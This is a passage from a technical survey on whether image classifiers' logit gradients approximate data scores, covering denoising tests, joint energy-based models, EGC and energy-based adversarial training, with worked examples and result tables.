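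Most of what makes an array look like a photograph is probably of this shared kind. Smooth skies, sharp edges and plausible lighting occur with cows and horses alike. A photograph of 64 by 64 pixels is about 19,000 bits away from static, according to measurements by Guth and colleagues. By Bayes' rule, log p(x | c) exceeds log p(x) by log p(c | x) − log p(c), which is at most 10 bits with a thousand equally common classes. If photographers stamped a watermark on every picture, whatever its class, the ideal classifier would not reveal it.

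Statisticians knew this long before deep learning, and *Semi-supervised Logistic Learning Based on Exponential Tilt Mixture Models* (2019) traces the result to papers of the 1970s. Logistic regression amounts to assuming that the density of one class is the density of the other times exp(β₀ + β₁·x). Fitting it estimates β₀ and β₁ but leaves the density being multiplied free, and no finite set of parameters describes that density. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) relies on the same fact when it trains a classifier to tell old data from new. If the loss is close enough to its minimum, the classifier yields the ratio of two densities that are close to the true ones. The method doesn't need to recover either density, and it never does.

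Minka (2005) argued in *Discriminative models, not discriminative training* that a discriminative model is a model of images and labels together, p(c | x, θ) p(x | θ′), in which the parameters θ and θ′ are independent. Fitting it to labelled data therefore splits into two separate problems, and training a classifier solves only the problem for θ.

### The two data points as classes

The data points +1 and −1 from the denoising example show how far apart a score and a classifier's gradient can be. Let each point be a class of its own, keep the noise at σ = 0.5, and consider the class +1. Its noisy values follow a single bell curve around 1, so its class score is (1 − y)/σ², or 4(1 − y). The ideal classifier is a sigmoid:

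$$p(+1 \mid y) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-8y)}$$

At y = 0.5 the class score is 2.0 and the overall score, computed earlier, is 1.856, so the difference is 0.144. The gradient of the sigmoid's logarithm has the same value, because it is 8 times the probability of the other class, and 8 × 0.018 = 0.144. A denoiser conditioned on the class returns exactly 1, and one that isn't returns 0.964. Dividing their difference by 0.25 also gives 0.036/0.25 = 0.144.

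| y | Score of class +1 | Overall score | Classifier's gradient for +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 8 | 0.003 | 7.997 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.856 | 0.144 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.003 | 0.003 |
| 3 | −8 | −8.000 | 0.0000000003 |

The classifier's gradient is the class score minus the overall score. It nearly equals the class score at −1, where the other class has its peak and the overall score is close to zero, and equals it at 0, midway between the two classes, where the overall score is zero. Beyond +1, the classifier's gradient and the class score differ. The value 3 is very improbable because it lies four standard deviations from +1, and the class score there is −8, which points strongly back toward +1. The classifier's gradient is almost zero and still points outward, because a larger y makes +1 even more certain relative to −1. Gradient ascent on the class probability from 0 therefore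 passes +1 without stopping, even though the classifier labels every point along the way correctly.

The same sigmoid also fits quite different data. Put the two points at +4 and −4 and let the noise have σ = 1. The log-odds are 2 × 4 × y/1 = 8y, exactly as before, so the ideal classifier is identical at every y. But at y = 3 the score of the positive class is now (4 − 3)/1 = +1. In one dataset a probable example lies inward from 3, in the other it lies outward, and the classifier gives no hint which. (The function h that converts the first dataset into the second is proportional to exp(1.5y²).)

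### Settling the free part

A network's logits can be log-densities. In the two-point example, they could be −2(y − 1)² and −2(y + 1)², and the gradient of the first would be 4(1 − y), the exact class score. The logits 4y and −4y produce the same predictions, but their gradients are 4 and −4 everywhere. The first pair equals the second plus a common shift of −2y² − 2, so cross-entropy alone does not favor either pair.

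Ordinary training often leads to the wrong pair of logits. The derivatives of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits always add up to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the last layer's weight vectors over the classes. Weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, then drives this sum towards zero, and the average of the logits ends up the same for every image. This fixes the free part of the logits in a way unrelated to how common each image is. The implied log p(x) becomes minus the average of the log-probabilities of all the classes, which is high wherever some classes are nearly ruled out. In the two-point example, the logits become 4y and −4y, and their log-sum-exp has a gradient of +4 at y = 3, where the true overall score is −8.

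If such a network is otherwise an ideal classifier, the gradient of a class's logit equals the score of that class minus the unweighted average of all the class scores. Like the class-probability gradient, it is a comparison between classes, so reading it as the score of p(x | c) would be a mistake.

An architecture that encoded a correct assumption about the data could determine what the gradient leaves free. For example, if each logit must be the log-density of a bell curve with standard deviation 0.5, log-odds of 8y force the centres to be ±1. Without the fixed standard deviation, curves centred at ±4 could give the same classifier. Minka describes the general version, in which θ is linked to θ′ so that whatever the model learns about the images also constrains the classifier, though the quality of the result depends on the link being correct.

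The remaining option is to train for the part of the distribution that classification leaves free. Grathwohl and colleagues fit the log-sum-exp to the images, while Thiry and Guth give log p(y) a separate term and train it by denoising. Training an ordinary classifier on noisy images is not enough, because the correct target for its gradient is then a difference of denoisers, from which neither denoiser can be recovered alone.

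Srinivas and Fleuret started from the observation that logit gradients in standard networks look structured, even though the loss would permit almost any gradients. They conjectured that something in training aligns the implied density with the data, and tested whether strengthening this alignment improves the gradients. Non-identifiability is compatible with their conjecture and shows only that the alignment cannot come from the labels and the loss alone. It also doesn't apply to the clock pictures of Lee and colleagues, who took their direction from the network's weights, which can differ between two networks that make identical predictions.

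## Tests of whether a gradient field describes one distribution

A field that assigns a vector to every image may not be the score of any distribution. To be the score of noisy photographs at noise level σ, it must be the gradient of a single function f, and exp(f) must have a finite integral. The curvature of f must also match the uncertainty that the noise leaves about the clean image, and the functions for different noise levels must be consistent with each other. A classifier's logit gradient always meets the first two conditions, because the logit is a single function and a bounded pixel range makes the integral finite, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee the other two.

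### Fields that are not gradients

For images of two pixels, the arrows of the field (−x₂, x₁) circle the origin. No density has this field as its score, because following the arrows once around the unit circle would raise the log-density by 2π, yet the log-density must be the same on returning to the starting point. The field also fails a local test. If it were the gradient of a function f, the derivative of its first component with respect to x₂ and the derivative of its second with respect to x₁ would both equal ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂, but they are −1 and 1. For larger images, the whole matrix of such derivatives has to be symmetric, and mathematicians call a field that passes this test everywhere conservative.

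All three input gradients of a classifier pass this test, because each is the derivative of a single number. A denoising network outputs an entire image, and nothing in its design makes the effect of input pixel i on output pixel j equal to the effect of input pixel j on output pixel i. Thiry and Guth cite a proof by Saremi (2019) that such a network's score is a gradient only under very restrictive conditions, and a finding by Mohan and colleagues (2020) that the scores of trained denoisers are close to being gradients. The deviation may not matter much for generating images, since Horvat and Pfister (2024), whom they also cite, found that the non-conservative part of the score does not affect diffusion sampling, although estimating the dimension of the data requires a conservative denoiser.

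Classifiers do better than denoisers on this test, but trivially, since the gradient of any differentiable function passes it. The field that Lee and colleagues extract from a network's weights also passes, because it is the input gradient of a single alignment objective.

### A finite integral and the right scale

Many classifiers use the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The logits of such a classifier are piecewise linear, so they eventually change at a constant rate along any straight line away from the data. If a logit rises throughout even a narrow cone of directions, the integral of its exponential is infinite.

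The log-sum-exp has a more serious problem, because the density it implies may be impossible to normalize. Weight decay tends to make the average of the logits the same number a for every image, and the log-sum-exp is then at least a plus the logarithm of the number of classes. The implied density therefore has a positive lower bound over an infinite space, so its integral is infinite. In the two-point example, with logits 4y and −4y, the sum of the exponentials is at least 2 everywhere.

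Restricting the pixel range formally fixes this, and Lee and colleagues clamp every pixel to between 0 and 1 after each step. But if we restrict y to between −3 and 3, the logits 4y and −4y put 86% of the probability within 0.5 of either end, where only about 0.1% of the noisy data fall when σ = 0.5.

The alternative is to add a term that lowers the density far from the data. *Classification Diffusion Models* (Yadin, Elata and Michaeli, 2024) trains a classifier to predict the amount of noise in an image, with pure Gaussian noise as one of the classes. The density of pure noise is known, and multiplying it by a ratio of the classifier's probabilities gives the density at any other noise level. The Gaussian factor falls off as exp(−‖x‖²/2), faster than the exponential of any piecewise linear logit can rise. The gradient of the known log density also supplies the one vector that an ordinary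 classifier lacks.

Even if the integral is finite, the logits can have the wrong scale. Doubling all of them leaves the predicted class unchanged, but it squares each implied class density before renormalisation and so doubles its score. For the class +1, the correct logit −2(y − 1)² becomes −4(y − 1)², and the standard deviation of the implied density shrinks from 0.5 to 0.35. At y = 0.5, the gradient rises from 2 to 4. With σ² still 0.25, y + σ² times the gradient then gives 1.5 instead of the correct value, 1.

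Training encourages overconfidence because, once a network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up its logits reduces the loss further. An overconfident classifier implies densities that are too sharply peaked. Engineers often correct overconfidence by dividing the logits by a constant, the temperature, chosen on held-out images. This corrects the differences between logits but not the part common to all of them.

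### Curvature and uncertainty

Tweedie's formula has a second-order companion. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of log p(x | y) with respect to y is (x − y)/σ² minus the score, which equals (x − E[x | y])/σ². Moving y a little therefore shifts probability towards the candidates that lie in the direction of the move, and the posterior mean changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[x \mid y]}{\partial y} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}[x \mid y]}{\sigma^2}$$

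Here Cov[x | y] is the covariance matrix of the clean image given the noisy one, with the uncertainty about each pixel on its diagonal. Differentiating Tweedie's formula directly gives I + σ²H for the same rate, where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of log p_σ. Hence

$$\mathrm{Cov}[x \mid y] = \sigma^2 (I + \sigma^2 H)$$

In *Estimating High Order Gradients of the Data Distribution by Denoising*, Meng, Li and colleagues (2021) trained networks to estimate H and used this identity to map the uncertainty, which was larger near edges than in plain backgrounds. For a noisy handwritten 7, the main directions of uncertainty contained the shapes of both a 7 and a 9.

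Variance can't be negative in any direction, so I + σ²H can't have a negative eigenvalue. This means log p_σ never curves downwards more sharply than the log density of the noise. Thiry and Guth computed eigenvalues for one noisy picture, using a classifier they had also trained to denoise. The largest was 2.71, so the variance in that direction was 2.71 times that of the noise. The two nearest zero were 0.000028 and −0.000019. The negative one is a trivial violation, but they did not report the most negative eigenvalue.

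In the two-point example at y = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the second derivative of log p_σ is −2.87. The remaining variance is 0.25 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.87), or 0.071, which agrees with 1 − 0.964² computed from the two candidates directly. Now let a ReLU network represent log p_σ. Inside each linear piece its gradient is constant and its Hessian is zero, so the formula gives σ² at every point:

| y | True variance of x given y | Variance implied by a zero Hessian |
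|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.0013 | 0.25 |

A variance of 0.25 is just the noise variance σ², so it reflects the noise level and nothing about the data. Using the log-sum-exp of ReLU logits as log p_σ doesn't help. Within each region where the logits are linear, it curves only upwards, so the implied variance is never below σ² in any direction.

This argument against the gradient itself is weaker than it looks. A function made of many small linear pieces can follow a curved function closely, with all the curvature in the jumps in the gradient between pieces, and its gradient might still be a fair approximation to the score. The jumps cause more trouble in training. Each ReLU is either on or off, and the input gradient depends on the layers' biases only through these on/off states. A small change in a bias almost never changes a state, so a loss on the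 input gradient provides no signal for adjusting the biases to move the boundaries between pieces.

Smooth activations remove this obstacle. Thiry and Guth used the GELU, a rounded version of the ReLU, following earlier work on denoising with the gradient of a network. Smoothness alone doesn't make the curvature accurate. On data from a 100-dimensional Gaussian with σ = 0.01, Meng and colleagues differentiated a score network trained by denoising and obtained a mean squared error of 43.8 in the Hessian. Reducing the random variation in the training loss lowered the error to 9.4, and the best network trained to predict the Hessian directly reached 1.8.

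### Agreement between noise levels

Adding more noise to the images blurs their density further. Suppose the extra noise has a small variance δ. The new density at y is the average of the old density over small random displacements. The first-order changes cancel because displacements in opposite directions are equally likely, and the second-order changes leave δ/2 times the sum of the second derivatives, written Δ. This is the heat equation:

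$$\frac{\partial p_\sigma}{\partial (\sigma^2)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta p_\sigma$$

Dividing by p_σ turns it into a condition on the log-density:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_\sigma}{\partial (\sigma^2)} = \tfrac{1}{2} \left( \Delta \log p_\sigma + \| \nabla \log p_\sigma \|^2 \right)$$

At y = 0 and σ = 0.5 in the two-point example, the score is zero and the second derivative of the log-density is 12. The log-density there must therefore rise at a rate of 6 per unit of σ², and differentiating the bell curves with respect to σ² gives the same rate.

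Even networks trained specifically to estimate scores can fail to describe one distribution. In *Score-Based Diffusion Models as Principled Priors for Inverse Imaging*, Feng, Smith and colleagues (2023) trained such a network on 16 by 16 images from a Gaussian distribution whose true score they could compute. They estimated the score of nearly clean images both by reading the network's output at almost no noise and by differentiating a log-probability that combines its outputs over all noise levels. A consistent network would give the same estimate both ways, but the combined estimate was closer to the true direction. Using the direct output to restore images produced a wrong distribution of restored images.

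An ordinary classifier has no input for σ, so it computes one f for all noise levels. The variance of a noisy pixel is its clean variance plus σ², so the true densities differ at every level and f can match at most one of them. However, f could instead be the log-density of a mixture of noisy images from all levels. Its gradient would then be the average of the scores at the separate levels, each weighted by the probability of that level given the image. Graininess usually reveals the noise level of a large photograph, and then the average is nearly the correct score. The model of Thiry and Guth also lacks a noise-level input, but they trained it on noisy images.

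Standard classifiers see little or no such noise in training. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) finds that they lose accuracy on noisy images and that their gradients become unstable and uninformative. Giving the classifier a denoised estimate of the image restores much of the accuracy and makes the gradients more stable, though not to the level of a robust classifier. This improvement depends on a separate denoiser, so it is not evidence that the classifier itself has learned a score.

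### The denoising test

Tweedie's formula suggests a direct test that does not require knowing the density:

1. Take photographs from outside the training set and add Gaussian noise of known σ, in the same brightness units as the gradient.
2. Compute the gradient of the log-sum-exp at the noisy image y. (A class's logit gradient also works, if the comparison is with a denoiser that receives the label.)
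3. Add σ² times the gradient to y.
4. Average the squared difference from the clean image over pixels and photographs, and repeat for several values of σ.
5. Compare the result with the error of the unchanged noisy image, which is σ², and with that of a network trained to denoise similar photographs.

The score points towards the mean of the clean candidates only if the noise is Gaussian. *Energy-Tweedie* shows that with Laplace noise, which produces more large deviations, the score points roughly towards their median.

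Squared error is the right measure because the posterior mean minimises it. For any other estimate the error splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\| y + \sigma^2 \nabla f(y) - x \|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\| \mathbb{E}[x \mid y] - x \|^2 + \sigma^4\, \mathbb{E}\,\| \nabla f(y) - \nabla \log p_\sigma(y) \|^2$$

A denoiser's error thus exceeds the best possible error by σ⁴ times the squared error of its score estimate. Nobody knows the best possible error for photographs, so the error of a good trained denoiser has to serve instead. *On the Asymptotic Mean Square Error Optimality of Diffusion Models* (2024) avoids this substitution by testing denoisers on artificial data drawn from mixtures of Gaussians, for which a formula gives the best estimate. It includes the unchanged noisy input as a baseline.

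The two-point example is also simple enough for exact comparison. With σ = 0.5, the errors are:

| Estimate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| The noisy value, unchanged | 0.25 |
| Logits −2(y − 1)² and −2(y + 1)² | 0.069 |
| The same logits, doubled | 0.31 |
| Logits 4y and −4y | 1.32 |

The second and fourth rows come from classifiers with identical, ideal class probabilities, yet one is the best possible denoiser and the other is five times worse than doing nothing. A more lenient test would allow for errors of scale by multiplying the gradient by a constant fitted to the data. For the logits 4y and −4y, the best constant is −0.07, which lowers the error only from 0.25 to 0.245, so the gradient's direction is wrong as well as its length.

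Yadin and colleagues published the nearest measurement on a network trained with cross-entropy alone. Their classifier predicted which of about a thousand noise levels had been applied to an image, and they proved that the gradient of an ideal classifier of this kind gives the best denoiser. On CIFAR-10, the mean squared error of the predicted noise was 0.225 after training with cross-entropy alone and 0.028 after adding a denoising loss, while the cross-entropy changed little, from 4.49 to 4.37. A rough calculation, assuming the usual schedule of noise levels, gives an error of about 0.2 for a classifier with zero gradient. Training with cross-entropy alone therefore apparently did not help with denoising.

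Yadin and colleagues attribute the failure to inaccurate logits for noise levels far from the correct one. Cross-entropy training made the logits accurate near the correct level, but the denoiser also depends on the logit for pure noise, which may be hundreds of levels away. Training with the denoising loss alone instead leaves a constant undetermined at each noise level, which doesn't affect the gradient but makes the density wrong.

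Thiry and Guth tested a classifier of objects, though one trained to denoise through its gradient as well. They measured quality in decibels, where higher is better, on CIFAR-10 pictures with brightness from 0 to 255. DnCNN and DRUNet are ordinary denoising networks, and the first row follows from the noise level:

| Estimate | σ = 15 | σ = 25 | σ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy image, unchanged | 24.6 | 20.2 | 14.2 |
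| DnCNN | 32.05 | 29.07 | 25.23 |
| DRUNet | 32.12 | 29.20 | 25.52 |
| Classifier also trained to denoise | 31.90 | 29.00 | 25.25 |

A classifier's gradient can therefore be a good denoiser after suitable training. Thiry and Guth list no denoising result for their standard ResNet-18, which was trained only to classify. A short search found no published denoising measurement for any standard classifier trained only on object labels. Thiry and Guth quote Hurault and colleagues (2021), who found that the gradient of a standard classification architecture denoised poorly. Those networks were trained to denoise, so the result is evidence against the architecture but doesn't show how well a network trained only on labels would denoise.

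Lee and colleagues call their field a score but report no denoising error either. They normalise their alignment objective layer by layer, so the length of the field has no fixed relation to a log-density, and only the lenient test with a fitted constant would be fair to it. The test would also have to leave out the penalty on rough images that they add in some runs, because this hand-written prior would remove some noise whatever the network had learned.

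## Training a classifier to model its inputs as well

Adding the same amount to all of an image's logits does not change the cross-entropy, so several groups have added a second training objective to constrain the logits' common level. Some methods draw images from the density that the logits imply and adjust the logits until those images resemble the training photographs. Others train the gradient of the log-density to remove noise. If training succeeds, the gradients approximate the scores of the data distribution because the objective requires it.

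### Joint energy-based models

Grathwohl and colleagues turned their reading of the logits as log-densities into a training method, and called the result a joint energy-based model, or JEM. They split the log of the joint density into two terms:

$$\log p(x, c) = \log p(c \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

Cross-entropy trains log p(c | x) as usual. The other term, log p(x), equals F(x) − log Z, where F is the log-sum-exp of the logits. Papers call −F(x) the energy of an image, so a low energy means a high density. Nobody can compute Z for images, but its effect on training is easier to handle. The derivative of log Z with respect to the network's weights θ is the average derivative of F over images drawn from the model, so

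$$\nabla_\theta \log p(x) = \nabla_\theta F(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta F(x')\right]$$

A training step therefore raises F on photographs and lowers it on images drawn from the model. These changes cancel on average once the model's density matches the density of the photographs.

In the two-point example, training on cross-entropy alone would not correct the logits 4y and −4y, although they put most of the implied density near the ends of the allowed range. Training with the density term as well lowers F near the ends and raises it around +1 and −1, which can be done by adding the same function to both logits.

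For images, one training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled photographs and compute the cross-entropy.
2. Take a batch of starting images from a buffer of 10,000 earlier samples, replacing about one in twenty with random static.
3. Move each starting image 20 steps along the gradient of F, adding a little noise at each step.
4. Change the weights so as to lower the cross-entropy, raise F on the photographs and lower F on the new samples.
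5. Put the new samples in the buffer.

The noise in step 3 is far too weak for Langevin sampling. The step size is 1, which requires noise with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, but Grathwohl and colleagues used 0.01. They acknowledge that this no longer validly samples from the density. The weak noise also distorts the scale of the gradient. Their pixel values run from −1 to 1 and their training images carry added noise with σ = 0.03, so a true score would typically be about 1/0.03, or 33, at each pixel. One step of size 1 along such a gradient would push most pixels far out of range. The gradient of F in a working JEM must therefore be much smaller than the score, even where its direction is right.

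Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Each step takes about as much as one ordinary training update, and training on CIFAR-10 took 36 hours on one GPU. Starting every sample from fresh static would have needed at least 80 steps, and even then the models eventually diverged. The buffer reduced this to 20 steps but made training less stable. Occasionally a sample from the buffer had a far higher energy than the rest and dominated the weight update. Clipping such values either failed to stabilise training or made the model worse, so Grathwohl and colleagues restarted diverged models from a saved checkpoint, lowered the learning rate or doubled the number of steps. The buffer also made a sample's class depend on how long it had been there. Samples nearly always looked like frogs after few steps and like cars after many.

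The resulting classifier labelled 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard network of the same type. Most of this loss came from removing batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using the other images in the batch, since the standard network got 93.6% without it. JEM scored 38.4 on the usual measure of image quality, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a fixed network's responses to generated and real images. Lower is better, and the annealed Langevin sampler of Song and Ermon scored about 25. JEM's inception score, another measure of quality where higher is better, was about 7.8. It rose to 8.76, which appeared to match the best generators of the time, when only the tenth of samples that the classifier labelled most confidently were counted. This selection raises the score because the measure rewards images that are easy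 to label.

Under the learned density, the 100 generated images with the highest log p(x) were all cars. Within each class, the most probable images had a centred object on a white background. Guth and colleagues likewise found that sparse photographs are more probable than densely textured ones, but this does not explain why cars ranked highest.

A good density should also be lower on pictures from other sources. Grathwohl and colleagues measured how often JEM gives a random CIFAR-10 picture a higher log p(x) than a random picture from elsewhere, where guessing gives 50%. JEM scored 67% against photographs of house numbers and 75% against faces. Replacing log p(x) with an ordinary classifier's highest class probability gave 93% and 62%. The length of JEM's gradient worked better than its density, with 83% and 79%.

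Later work has mostly tried to improve the sampler. *JEM++* (2021) keeps the objective and aims to make sampling faster and more stable. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that others have replaced the sampling loop with a separately trained generator, and that researchers have tested these models almost exclusively on images. The problem is not settled. *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (2026) still compares samplers on CIFAR-10, and *Joint Flow Matching* (2026) describes both sampling and image quality as weaknesses of the approach.

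### Training the gradient to remove noise

Denoising score matching avoids the sampling loop, because it needs only photographs with added noise. Chao and colleagues used it to correct a classifier's class-probability gradient. By Bayes' rule, this gradient plus the score of the images equals the score of the class, and noisy images from that class supply a target for the sum:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E} \left\| \nabla_y \log p(c \mid y) + s(y) - \frac{x - y}{\sigma^2} \right\|^2$$

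Here s(y) comes from a separate score network that is trained first and then frozen. In the two-point example at y = 0.5, the loss is smallest when the classifier's gradient for +1 equals its exact value, 0.144.

When Chao and colleagues trained a classifier on their two crescents with cross-entropy alone, the error of its gradient grew while the cross-entropy kept falling. The new loss was unstable on real images when used alone, so they combined it with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, they used the resulting classifier to guide a score network towards a chosen class, and the FID improved from 4.10 to 2.25. A classifier trained on the generated images and tested on real ones scored 58%, up from 38%, which suggests that the images matched their intended classes better. Multiplying the original gradient by a constant, a common remedy, made individual images look more typical but reduced their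 variety, and the FID rose to 12.48.

This loss does not determine the free part of the logits, because it contains only the class-probability gradient. All the information about p(y) is in the separate score network.

Guo, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *EGC*, trained the log-sum-exp itself. A forward pass through their network turns a noisy image into logits, and a backward pass gives the gradient of the log-sum-exp. Training pushes this gradient towards minus the added noise, rescaled to unit variance for stability, as in most diffusion models. The gradient therefore estimates σ times the score. The full loss is the squared error of this gradient plus the cross-entropy, which has a weight of only 0.001 on CIFAR-10.

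EGC reached 95.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an FID of 3.30. An ordinary classifier of similar size reached 95.6%, and DDPM, a standard diffusion model, had an FID of 3.17. Training with labels improved EGC's image generation, since its FID was 5.36 without the classification loss. EGC's network was a U-Net, which has shortcuts that carry fine detail from early layers to late ones. When Guo and colleagues replaced it with a standard ResNet classifier, the accuracy stayed at 95.9% but the FID rose to 7.15. Two classifiers can therefore have the same training and the same accuracy but differ considerably in how well their gradients model the images.

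On ImageNet, EGC reached 78.9% accuracy and an FID of 6.05, working on codes from a separately trained autoencoder rather than on pixels. The autoencoder compressed each image to a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers at each position. The gradient is therefore a direction in the space of codes, and the autoencoder supplies much of the detail in the final image.

Thiry and Guth worked on pixels and kept a ResNet, but changed it so that its backward pass would be a better denoiser. They obtained the log-density from the network's last layer of features, h(y):

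$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(w^\top h(y)\right)^2 - \log Z$$

The vector w is learned. The class logits enter only through the softmax, so their log-sum-exp is unconstrained and the score is the gradient of the quadratic term. In the terms used earlier, Thiry and Guth chose the function to add to every logit and then trained it.

Their changes to the ResNet follow from how its gradient is computed. The forward pass shrinks the image to a few features and the backward pass expands them again, so together they resemble a U-Net. They added side connections to the forward pass to imitate the U-Net's shortcuts. Batch normalisation behaves differently in training and in use, especially in the backward pass, so they replaced it with group normalisation, which treats each image separately, and used fewer normalisation layers. They also used smooth activations and removed all the additive constants,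 as Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli had done in their denoiser. In their tests, every change improved both classification and denoising, except that removing the constants made denoising very slightly worse.

The loss is an unweighted sum of cross-entropy and denoising error. Thiry and Guth computed the cross-entropy on artificial blends of photographs, a common way to raise accuracy, and the denoising error on natural photographs. They admit that this contradicts the idea of modelling one joint distribution, but it raised accuracy without hurting denoising.

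| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Denoising at σ = 25 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 96.5% | not applicable | 0.7 hours |
| Adapted ResNet, classification only | 96.1% | not applicable | 0.7 hours |
| Adapted ResNet, denoising only | not applicable | 29.28 dB | 1.3 hours |
| Adapted ResNet, both | 96.3% | 29.00 dB | 1.3 hours |

Thiry and Guth conclude that learning to denoise improves classification. They have a theoretical reason to expect this, since a model that can represent the true joint distribution needs fewer examples to learn the class probabilities if it also learns from the images. But measured accuracy rose from 96.1% to 96.3%, a gain of about 20 of the 10,000 test images. On full-sized ImageNet photographs, the joint model was slightly less accurate than a standard ResNet-18, at 68.6% against 69.8%, and took 208 hours to train instead of 96. Being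 able to train at that size is still a clear advance on JEM, whose sampling had limited it to small images.

The joint model also resisted adversarial attacks better than the standard ResNet-18 but not as well as JEM, so better denoising does not automatically mean more robustness. In preliminary experiments, its samples were worse than those from ordinary diffusion models, even though its denoising error was close to that of dedicated denoisers. Thiry and Guth suspect that the gradient of a ResNet is poorly suited to representing a score, which fits the difference that Guo and colleagues found between their two architectures. The noise range may also contribute, because training only went up to σ = 100 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and generating an image from scratch starts with much more noise.

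Denoising also teaches a model little about the relative probabilities of widely separated groups of images, as the two-point example showed. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) adds a loss for predicting which noise level an image came from, much as Yadin and colleagues did. Unlike the score within each group, this loss changes when the proportions of the groups change.

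### Adding adversarial images

A JEM is more robust than an ordinary classifier, but much less so than a network that has gone through adversarial training, which teaches it to classify images altered slightly to mislead it. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, compared the energies of clean CIFAR-10 images with those of their altered versions. They then proposed a method called EB-JDAT, which reduces the difference directly:

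| Training | Mean energy gap | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.18 | 0.06% |
| JEM | 5.93 | 7.28% |
| SADAJEM, a later version of JEM | 2.66 | 43.64% |
| Adversarial training | 1.46 | 55.08% |
| EB-JDAT | 0.89 | 68.76% |

The attack is PGD, which follows the gradient of the loss in small steps. The original table of gaps lists 66.12% for EB-JDAT, but the main comparison lists that figure as its accuracy under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. If we read the energies as log-densities, an attack makes an image about 26,000 times less probable on average for the standard network, compared with 2.4 times for EB-JDAT.

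These numbers don't show that a better density causes robustness. In their plots, Jiang and colleagues use minus the logit of the correct class as the energy, and an attack succeeds by lowering that logit relative to the others, so the gap and the accuracy are bound to be related. The gap also grows with the scale of the logits, which can vary between training methods.

EB-JDAT models three things together: the clean image x, an altered version x̃, and the class.

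$$p(x, \tilde{x}, c) = p(x)\; p(\tilde{x} \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, \tilde{x})$$

Training uses Langevin samples for the p(x) term, as in JEM. For p(x̃ | x), each training iteration starts near a clean image and takes five steps that raise the energy, with a small limit on how much any pixel can change. It then adjusts the weights to bring the altered image's energy back towards the clean image's energy. Training uses cross-entropy for the remaining term.

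The best version of EB-JDAT classified 90.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 66.1% under AutoAttack. Of the adversarial training methods in the comparison that used no extra data, the most robust reached 55.5% under AutoAttack and 87.7% on clean images. A method that added a million generated images came closer, with 63.4% under AutoAttack and 91.1% on clean images. EB-JDAT's FID was 27.4, which is better than JEM's but about eight times EGC's.

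Jiang and colleagues also switched off parts of the objective, in a version built on JEM++:

| Terms used | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class only | 88.95% | 62.96% | 173.5 |
| Class and altered images | 89.84% | 64.69% | 42.6 |
| All three | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.7 |

Nearly all the improvement in image quality came from comparing clean images with their altered neighbours. The Langevin samples, which are supposed to teach the model p(x), added little. This may be because most of the information about the density near a photograph comes from knowing which small changes make it worse. The first row needs some caution because that model collapsed at epoch 41.

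FID is also an unreliable measure of the gradient in these models because it depends on where sampling starts. Jiang and colleagues report two FIDs for the same classifier, which came from an earlier method that combined adversarial training with an energy-based view. The FID was 30.7 when sampling started from images based on the principal components of the data, and 177.9 when it started from the images they used for their own model. A good starting image already contains much of what FID measures, so the gradient may contribute only part of the result.

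### What carries over to ordinary classifiers

All these classifiers have a useful density because they were trained to have one. Their gradients are therefore weak evidence about a classifier trained on labels alone, even one with the same architecture and accuracy. Grathwohl and colleagues generated their photographs with networks trained with the extra term, although they write of having found "a generative model hidden within every standard discriminative model". Their one comparison with an ordinary classifier is evidence against that claim. They started from noise and changed the image until the probability of "car" exceeded 0.9. With the ordinary classifier, the image was still unstructured noise at that point, whereas with JEM it had recognisable features of cars.

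Reusing an existing classifier raises the same difficulty. *Repurposing a Speech Classifier for Guided Diffusion-Based Speech Generation* (2026) keeps a trained classifier fixed and computes gradients from its log-sum-exp, as in JEM. It feeds these gradients and the classifier's activations into another network, which learns the score by denoising. Such gradients may contain useful information about the data, but good results from this method would not show that they were close to a score before the second network processed them.

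Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of what the density objective changes, in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*. They trained eleven JEMs with the same architecture and data, and varied only the balance between the two objectives, from pure classification (α = 0) to pure density modelling (α = 1). At α = 0, maps of the image regions that mattered to the decision were diffuse and fragmented. At α = 0.3, the maps concentrated on the object and agreed best with the regions people had marked as informative. At higher values, they lost focus again.

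Chang Ortega and colleagues also used pictures that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another. The models classified by outline more often as α increased, up to about 70% of the time for the best mixed models. Moving these pictures along the gradient of the log-sum-exp, with a little noise, strengthened the preference for outlines when α was at least 0.3 but had almost no effect at α = 0.

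The ImageNet models in these experiments took codes from a pretrained autoencoder as input, so the results may not carry over exactly to networks that work on pixels. Still, the density objective changed the models' decisions as well as their gradients. Adding it to a classifier to see what that classifier has learned would produce a different classifier that relies less on texture, and its gradients might not show the texture shortcut that the original used.

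## Why the gradients of robust classifiers resemble the data

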